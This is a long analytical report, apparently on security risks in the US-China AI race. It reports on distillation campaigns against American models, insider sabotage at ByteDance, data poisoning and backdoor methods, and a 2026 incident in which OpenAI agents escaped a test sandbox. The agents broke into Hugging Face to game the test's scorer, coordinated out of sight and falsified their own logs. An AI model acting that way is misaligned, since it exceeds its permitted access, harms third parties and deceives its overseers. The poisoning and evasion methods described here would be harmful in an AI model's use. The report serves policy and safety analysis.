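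Acting alone might not even protect that lead. If the competitor has not tightened security too, the thief can rob the competitor instead and get a model nearly as good. When several companies have similar models, the worst-protected one largely determines how safe the technology is. Each company therefore has less reason to pay for better protection, because the benefit depends on what the others do.

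If both American companies accept the three-month delay, their order stays the same and their country still has a nine-month lead. This is the main argument for a common security standard, or for the government paying part of the cost. Companies would still have to trust that their competitors were complying, and a weak standard might slow every company without protecting any of them. The argument also assumes that the Chinese company cannot catch up by other means during those three months. Formal race models can estimate the value of defence, but the estimates depend heavily on guesses about how likely a theft is and how much it would help the thief.

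Companies have selfish reasons to protect themselves. Customers may leave a developer that loses their data, and governments may refuse to share secrets with it. OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning to sell shares to the public, and investors will not want to buy a company whose most valuable asset has just been copied. But these plans also put pressure on both companies to keep releasing better products, and investors can see a late product more easily than weak security.

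### Strong security also hides a project

Security measures against spies may also make it harder for others to learn about the risks of a developer's work. In a company that keeps each team's work separate, few employees can tell whether the project as a whole is dangerous, and those who can are watched more closely. The public learned of the complaints at OpenAI because current or former staff knew about the problems and talked to reporters. Outside experts need access to a model to test it for dangerous abilities, but the security team sees each of them as another possible leak.

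Rival states would also see less of what AI companies are doing, and there is no equivalent at these companies of the inspectors who counted centrifuges at Natanz. A government that knows little about a rival's project may overestimate how advanced it is, and respond by speeding up its own work or considering sabotage. Better security could therefore reduce theft but intensify the race.

However, a developer does not have to hide everything equally. A thief wants the weights and the training methods, while an inspector mostly needs to know how much computing power a project uses, what the finished model can do and what precautions surround it. A company could let inspectors measure its electricity use and test its models inside a guarded building without letting them take anything out. Each arrangement like this gives an attacker another possible way in, so it would need its own protection.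 Such arrangements would also be easier to design before a company seals its networks than afterwards.

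## Distillation campaigns against American AI models

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which passes on some of the first model's abilities without a copy of its weights. Anyone with an account can question a commercial model and collect its answers, so guarding weights and meeting rooms does not prevent distillation. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of distilling American models covertly and on a huge scale. The Chinese government defended distillation as normal business.

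### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that answers the questions the "teacher" and the model that learns from the answers the "student". A developer that wants its student to get better at fixing software bugs might write thousands of example problems, collect the teacher's answers and throw out the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict each successive word of the remaining answers, which makes the student more likely to respond to similar problems in the same way. The answers are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the intermediate steps too. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then adjust the student to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

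A small set of answers can be useful for distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

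Leading laboratories also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation works better in-house because the owner can see the probability the teacher model gave every possible next word, while an outsider usually sees only the words it produced. The owner's student model therefore learns more from each example.

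The dispute is about training a model on the output of a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of output to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese developer that wants to train on Claude's output therefore has to hide its identity.

### Anthropic's allegations

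In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers reached Claude through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

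| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Why Anthropic blamed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would satisfy Chinese censors | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, image recognition, operating a computer | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
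| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges. It may not have gained the least, however. The Shanghai project managed with a thirtieth as many answers as DeepSeek collected, and some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is particularly valuable training material.

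Anthropic's evidence about who sent the requests seems fairly strong, since the company drew on several kinds of records and says that other companies saw the same actors on their services. But it did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. Logs also cannot show what a customer did with the answers or how much the answers helped. Anthropic came closest to seeing how a customer used the answers in the case of MiniMax, whose campaign it detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the allegations.

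### The official warning

The White House soon made similar accusations. In April its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that actors, most of them Chinese, were using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, as Gokce reported in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (2026).

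Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), on 8 September. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They say Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and they describe distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' work on AI.

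They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. Reuters found no such orders when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official documents, according to The Straits Times. In the official documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through the economy but does not tell companies to distil American models.

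Parts of the warning look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. They also mention that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for programming, which helps a competitor but is not distillation. These problems do not undermine the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every entry in the lists.

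Three weeks later, OpenAI further alleged in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that an attempt to extract "protected reasoning" had begun in early July. This is the working that a model does before it answers, which OpenAI hides from customers. Over two days in late July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but was not sure that a single group was behind all of it. Johnson noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI also said that the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

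### Replies from China, and whether this is theft

Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The company declined to comment on the September warning. In July, AI researchers had complained that US officials were making claims without evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). Those innovations do not rule out distillation, because Moonshot could have designed a better architecture and also trained the model partly on Claude's answers.

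China's Ministry of Commerce called the warning groundless. In a statement carried by Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, it described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere. It accused the United States of double standards because American companies have reported distilling Chinese models, and objected to "unfair terms" in American user agreements, including broad geographic restrictions. The double-standards charge is weaker than the ministry suggests because, by its own account, China's open-source models are available to companies worldwide, so an American developer does not need false accounts to use them.

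The two governments were slightly closer in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data, according to The Straits Times.

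There is a good argument that distillation is a breach of contract but not theft. Reuters says the technique is not illegal. The model's owner chose to sell the answers, the customer paid for them, and the owner still has its model. American trade-secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and a company that sends text to millions of customers is hardly doing that. On this view, Anthropic can close the accounts or sue for breach of its terms, but it cannot accuse anyone of stealing Claude.

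The argument is weaker for hidden reasoning, because the developer withholds it and the operators must defeat a safeguard to get it. Using false identities and disguising payments may also break other laws, whatever the legal status of the answers. A developer that openly bought a few thousand answers and trained on them would have a much better defence than one that did everything the agencies describe.

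### How far copying narrows a lead

An American official told Reuters that the government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in this question. Anthropic, which says that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, competes with Chinese developers and supports restrictions on selling them chips. It is easier to argue that those restrictions work if the developers' progress comes from copying.

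A teacher's answers are most useful in post-training, which improves how a model handles particular tasks. Pretraining comes first, takes most of the computing power, and gives the model its general knowledge and command of language. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would therefore mostly affect updates to existing models, while limits on computing power would do more to hold back the next generation. A student with weak pretraining may also learn to sound like its teacher without becoming as good at solving new problems.

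Recent delays in China fit this account. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. So the safeguards seem to have contributed to a delay of a month or so, whereas losing access to chips could cause a much longer one. These claims are anonymous, though, and people at a company with a late product have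 an incentive to blame somebody else.

Distillation also has a limit, because a student model can learn only from a teacher that is already available. The leader may have a better model in its laboratory, so a follower that only distils will stay behind. It can still do the leader a lot of commercial damage by selling a nearly as capable model for less. A follower that also does its own research could overtake the leader, especially if it uses the chips it saves for new experiments.

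Older evidence suggests that copying may discourage such research. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) studies East Germany, whose spies collected industrial secrets from West Germany during the Cold War. For each industry, it compares the amount of stolen information received with the productivity gap between the two countries. The gap shrank more in industries that received more information, so the spying helped. But East Germany never caught up, and the spying also appears to have crowded out its own research and development.

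The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Still, the parallel with East Germany is loose. Its spies took designs and technical documents, which can explain how something works, while a distiller sees only what a model produces. East German industry was also run by the state and had few competitors at home, whereas Chinese AI developers compete fiercely with one another and cannot get ahead by all copying the same teacher model. If copying does weaken a rival's research, blocking it may slow the rival at first but strengthen it later.

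### How the leader can respond

The most direct response is to keep suspected distillers out by checking customers' identities and looking for accounts that run day and night or reach their usage limit as soon as they open. But according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, resellers make fake identity documents and sometimes travel to poor countries to recruit people who can pass checks in person. Students, programmers and hobbyists use the same resellers, so strict checks also shut out many people who are not building a rival model. A distiller blocked by one company can also go to another, so the agencies want developers to share what they find.

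Governments can add penalties. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounts to theft, including adding companies to the Entity List. The list restricts foreign organisations' access to American technology. By mid-October the government had not added any of the accused companies to it over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

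A developer can also keep serving everyone but hide the model's reasoning. Keeping it hidden takes continual work, as the July campaign against OpenAI showed. That same month, independent researchers found related weaknesses in services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer exploit them after reporting them. Anthropic introduced further protections in October. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for customers to see why a model gave a wrong answer, and distillers can still train a student model on the finished answers.

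Some defences deliberately make a model's answers worse. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several that the agencies recommend, such as limiting the depth of a model's reasoning or quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. This is close to sabotage, since the developer is spoiling material that it expects a rival to train on. The rival can hardly object, having obtained the material under a false name, but these defences can also harm honest customers suspected by mistake, who pay for the best model and unknowingly receive worse answers. The agencies say Chinese developers already test the answers they collect for signs of such tampering.

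Delaying release gives the strongest protection. Suppose a follower needs four months to copy a skill from any model on sale. The follower trails by four months on that skill if the leader sells each new model as soon as it is ready, and by ten if the leader first keeps the model to itself for six months. But the leader loses six months of sales, which it may need to pay for its next model. The delay also achieves little if another American company releases an equally good model in the meantime.

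A leading developer can try to improve its models faster than others can copy them, but selling each improvement immediately gives competitors a better model to copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Faster research therefore extends the lead mainly through improvements the developer has not yet released, so a company worried about distillation has a reason to use its best model internally before selling access to it.

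## The ByteDance intern, and how training can be corrupted

Deliberate damage to a model's training is much rarer in the public record than distillation, which leaves the copied model working. One of the few public cases happened in the summer of 2024, when an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, interfered with a colleague's work on an AI research project. He had a grievance about computing power, and nobody has shown that a competitor was behind him. But a spy or a bribed employee could have had the same access, so the case gives some idea of what a rival might achieve.

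### The case against the intern

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, had interned at ByteDance for three years. In an internal notice of 5 November 2024, the company accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training runs because he was unhappy with how his team divided its resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and, according to Yicai, also reported him to his university and to two industry groups that fight corporate fraud.

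The public learned of the case in October from rumours on Chinese social media. These put the losses in the tens of millions of dollars and the number of affected processors above 8,000, according to the South China Morning Post. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported the dismissal under a headline that put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with training, but said claims about the damage contained "some exaggerations and inaccuracies", according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. ByteDance said the interference had affected one research project and none of its commercial products or large language models.

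*ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (Xu, 2024) reported that ByteDance sued Tian in November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often take employees to court, but Asia Financial's *ByteDance Sues Intern For $1.1 Million Over ‘AI Sabotage’* calls it unusual to sue an intern, and for so much. A company insider said that ByteDance had first left the matter to the university. It went to court because Tian kept denying the act, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him.

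The court ruled that Tian had broken his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away all his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, an October 2026 Chinese article that relays a Bloomberg interview with him. The amounts claimed and awarded are a better guide to the damage than the rumours. ByteDance had good reason to claim everything it could document, and it claimed about a tenth of the $10 million in the headline. The court awarded a sixteenth of that claim, although damages for breach of contract may depend on the contract's terms as well as on the harm.

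What Tian did is less clear. He now admits that he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and he calls this an eye for an eye. ByteDance's notice describes altered code, which is more serious because it can keep doing harm after its author has logged off. A ruling on breach of contract fits either account. 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a Taiwanese article, relays a third version, in which the project's training results fluctuated and a technical team could not find the cause. This version would matter most to anyone planning covert sabotage, but it is also the least certain. The only harm ByteDance complained of in its notice was wasted resources.

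The case did Tian's career little lasting harm. He was the lead author of an image-generation paper that won a best-paper award in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his start-up. A lawsuit may not do much to deter a researcher whose skills are in such demand.

In September 2024 an engineer named Wang carried out a cruder attack at another Beijing company. He logged into a group of servers that his department had stopped using and deleted the files of the company's AI games department. Maintenance staff noticed only after 17 hours, according to *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report based on the prosecutors' account. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material it had gathered over years and models it had built. The department's research stopped while staff tried to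 repair the damage. In March 2026 a court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

Simple measures might have prevented both incidents. Wang's employer had told staff they would no longer be allowed to use those servers, but his old password still worked. At ByteDance, requiring a second person to approve changes to shared code might have stopped the tampering described in the notice, though it would also have delayed every legitimate change.

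### What a rival could do with the same access

An attacker inside an AI developer could waste the company's computing time, quietly make its model worse, or plant a backdoor. These attacks differ in the access and skill they need, and in how soon the victim is likely to notice.

| Aim | Access | Skill | What the victim notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste computing time | An account that can stop other people's programs or delete their files | Little | Failed runs or missing files, usually within hours or days |
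| Quietly make the model worse | For a reliable effect, the training code or the developer's private training data | High, because the damage has to look like an ordinary disappointment | Poor or erratic results |
| Plant a backdoor | Public web pages for a simple one, private training data for a precise one | Moderate for a simple one, high for one that survives filters and testing | Nothing until somebody uses the trigger |

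Wasting computing time gains a rival little, because the victim can repair the damage and close the account responsible. To cause a longer delay, the attacker has to let training continue and spoil the result. Banerjee and Aarne list several ways a sabotaged model might be worse, such as being less intelligent or less able to act on its own. It could also need more computing power than it should, making it more expensive to run, though it might still do well on tests of ability.

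A hidden backdoor does not slow the developer down, but its discovery could change the race. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of the corrupted coding model, set in 2028, the American developer discovers the backdoor after nine months. Its customers can no longer tell which software is safe, so they have to rewrite much of it, and Chinese companies gain market share. An attacker who wanted to hurt a competitor's sales might therefore welcome the discovery, provided that nobody traced the backdoor to the attacker.

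Outsiders who plant text for use in pretraining cannot tell whether it will get through the developer's filters or affect the model as intended. Banerjee and Aarne compare the method to spraying and praying. It is also poorly suited to harming one particular rival, since every company that collects the same pages also collects the poisoned text. The attacker knows which pages it planted, so it can at least remove them from its own training data.

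Post-training is a more precise target. Its data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, who can study the filters and design material to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think that developers probably check this data less carefully because they expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff. They also regard junior researchers and engineers as a risk, because these people work directly on training and attract less attention than executives. American law may deter insiders less clearly than outside hackers. According to Banerjee and Aarne, no court has yet tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave them, unless a foreign government is involved.

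Some developers also train on users' ratings of answers, which lets outsiders influence post-training. Distillation, or training a model on a competitor's answers, may let that competitor influence it too. If the competitor notices the copying, it could plant a backdoor in its answers instead of just making them worse.

An intruder could also train a corrupted copy of a model elsewhere and swap it for the real one. Banerjee and Aarne take this threat seriously but think developers can guard against it by recording a checksum, a short code calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The developer can then check at each stage that it still has the model it trained. This takes few resources and does not slow research, but it cannot detect training data that was poisoned from the start.

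### The evidence for poisoning

The best-known experiment is a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. The researchers trained models of several sizes on text that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The largest models learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of their training data.

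The experiment suggests that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Many people had assumed the opposite, which would make larger models safer. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 leading models in which the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

However, the researchers put the 250 documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could get such documents past a company's filters. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. Leading commercial models are larger than any in the experiment and go through much more post-training.

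The result is also weaker evidence for sabotage than for backdoors. A rare trigger phrase is easy to poison because almost nothing else in the training data teaches the model how to respond to it. But a model learns ordinary programming from a vast number of good examples, so a few hundred bad ones would probably make little difference. Backdoors therefore have the strongest experimental support of these attacks, though they are the least likely to delay a rival.

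Other experiments suggest that filters have serious limits. In Phantom Transfer, an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the poisoned model would do. In another, a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from other examples, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in its training data. These attacks target post-training data, so an attacker would normally still need an insider.

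There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne say that they are already happening, citing the researcher who got past DeepSeek R1's safeguards with planted text. This suggests that an outsider's text can reach a leading model and affect it. But their source is an account that the researcher himself helped to write, and he was trying to unlock a model, which is easier to demonstrate than lasting damage to its abilities. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, saying in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the feasibility of tampering in practice has not been established. The two positions are compatible, because a model can be easy to poison in an experiment while a well-guarded company remains hard to attack, though much less so for someone who already works there.

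### Telling sabotage from a mistake

A developer that suspects tampering can examine the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years looking for ways to do this, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the results. One method looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but much less reliable on large, complex models. The other works backwards to find the input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's tests. The paper concludes that neither method is practical for today's large language models, because there are too many possible triggers. Even a developer that finds a backdoor cannot be sure of removing all of it without harming the model.

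Researchers have also found weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass may learn to rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker could exploit this mistake in much the same way as a deliberate backdoor. Finding a hidden trigger is therefore weak evidence that somebody put it there.

Rerunning part of the training on different machines can expose a sabotaged chip, but it helps less with poisoned data, because a second run on the same data will probably reproduce the fault. If the fault recurs, the cause is likely to be in the data or code, but the developer still has to find it and work out whether it was deliberate.

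These checks take time even if nobody has attacked. If a developer with a six-month lead spends a month investigating one disappointing model, it loses a sixth of that lead. A company that has found one saboteur may suspect sabotage in ordinary bugs for years, which would help a rival without any further attack. Ignoring every disappointing result is also risky, because a saboteur whose work is mistaken for a bug can continue, as the attackers at Natanz did.

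Developers risk blaming rivals wrongly, because ordinary failures are probably far more common than sabotage. Suppose 1,000 training runs go badly, ten of them because of sabotage. A test that catches 90 per cent of sabotage and wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary failures would flag nine sabotaged runs and 99 others. A developer that accused a rival whenever the test flagged a run would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. These figures are invented, but if sabotage is this rare, a test would have to be extremely accurate for most of the runs it flags to have been sabotaged. A mistaken accusation is more dangerous if governments have already threatened to sabotage each other's projects, because the accused state may expect an attack and act first.

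Both Chinese cases depended on evidence about people. Tian blamed another intern, and ByteDance could examine both interns' work to decide between them. Wang said he had deleted the files because he thought nobody needed them. Prosecutors rejected this after finding messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power for a private project that needed storage space. An American company that suspected a Chinese rival, or the reverse, could rarely obtain messages like these.

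## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out a task by taking many steps on a computer) broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Investigators later read the agents' messages and much of their reasoning, which victims of an attack can rarely do. Even so, neither company knew who was responsible until a week after the attack ended.

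OpenAI and Hugging Face are hardly rivals in the race to build advanced AI. Hugging Face mainly distributes other developers' work, and OpenAI was one of its customers, though the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls it a competitor of OpenAI. The agents broke in because they thought Hugging Face held something useful for a test they were taking, and they might have broken into a real competitor for the same reason.

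### From disclosure to admission

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had placed the models in isolated environments without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software. They then used login details left exposed online, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. They had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one of them. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

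Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these logins because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

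OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the software service since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed cyber tests two days later.

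### What the agents wanted

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

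Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks in ExploitGym. They were supposed to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof, but in some tasks the weakness could not be used that way. The agents soon worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in, but they believed the automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject a code obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the codes would have passed.

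After reconstructing about 17,600 actions, Hugging Face had reached the slightly different conclusion that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI said much the same in its first statement. METR's explanation is more convincing because its team could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 records, while Hugging Face mostly had to infer the purpose from what the agents did. Under both explanations, the agents were cheating on a test, so the difference caused no trouble here. In a dispute between governments, a victim could reconstruct every action correctly and still misjudge the motive, with worse results.

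METR's access was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which period they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and METR says these agents are often unreliable.

The attack was an accident on OpenAI's part, since no person decided on it, but "accident" describes the agents' part less well. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things", but METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

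### Identifying the attacker

Hugging Face quickly realised that it was not dealing with an ordinary human hacker. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf, quoted in ETN's Finnish article *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, says that many attempts arrived at once and that some were oddly clumsy. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the company reportedly suspected a frontier laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still wrongly assumed that people had started it. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that his staff had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop".

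Hugging Face could have identified the attacking model and still not known who was running it. The company analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because the American models it tried first refused to process malicious code. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an attack that used it could come from almost anywhere. An attacker's methods do not prove who it is either. Transluce, an AI research company, later reported that agents had tried to break into a Canadian and an American government website using methods it had previously linked to OpenAI. It was not confident enough to say that OpenAI was responsible, according to 444's Hungarian report *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026).

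The companies identified the culprit from the login details because both had lists of them and were willing to compare. Neither could have done so as quickly from its own records alone.

### If one company had been Chinese

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues against banning Chinese models because an American company used one to investigate an attack by another American company. The same attack on a Chinese developer would have been much harder to resolve.

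A Chinese victim would have seen a highly skilled intruder steal passwords and private code over a weekend. It might also have found an American company's server name in the evidence. American intelligence would have been an obvious suspect, although a third party could have planted the name to start a quarrel. If Beijing had asked Washington about the attack on 17 July, American officials could honestly have denied involvement, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Three days later, those officials would have learned that an American company was behind the attack. Chinese officials would then have had to decide whether the denial was a mistake or a lie, and they might already have retaliated.

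The comparison of stolen logins might never have happened if the victim had been a Chinese company. Such a company would have had little reason to share its list with a suspected attacker, and OpenAI might have hesitated to confess to a company backed by a rival government. The American and Chinese governments had not yet agreed on a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Even in the United States, OpenAI's admission was partly voluntary. AEI, an American think tank, says the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report. Still, Hugging Face had already gone public, so keeping quiet would have been risky.

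Chinese AI agents could also attack an American company by accident. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that papers from Chinese laboratories describe agents cheating and trying to break out of tests. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. The Chinese government might therefore learn what happened without telling the American victim, who could not tell from its silence whether it was hiding an embarrassing accident or a deliberate attack.

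### Proving an accident, or faking one

OpenAI had good evidence that it had not planned the attack. Agents in the same tests had attacked OpenAI's own systems, which a company trying to steal from another would be unlikely to want. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to cybersecurity tests. A spy would probably have looked for something more valuable. OpenAI then came forward and let outsiders examine the records. A determined state could stage all of this, but it would have to damage its own systems and reveal embarrassing weaknesses.

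METR wants a fuller investigation to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. METR's own narrower study of the Hugging Face break-in appeared 44 days after the attack ended, and a government that believes it is under attack may not wait that long.

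The records may be unreliable. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. A dishonest government could also invent logs after the fact. Developers could make that harder by regularly giving a neutral body checksums of their logs, so that later changes would be obvious. Checksums would not reveal a log that was false from the start, or an order someone gave in person.

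Sharing the logs with a rival also reveals how the models work. OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote, citing intellectual property. Hugging Face, which accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, has been pressing it to hand over the agents' records, according to The Next Web. The American and Chinese governments would find it much harder to exchange such records.

A state could bring about a deniable attack on a rival without ordering it. It could train its agents to be very persistent, give them a task whose answer was probably on the rival's computers, and contain them badly. If the agents broke in, even unaltered logs would show no instruction to do so. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, although there is no sign that it wanted this result.

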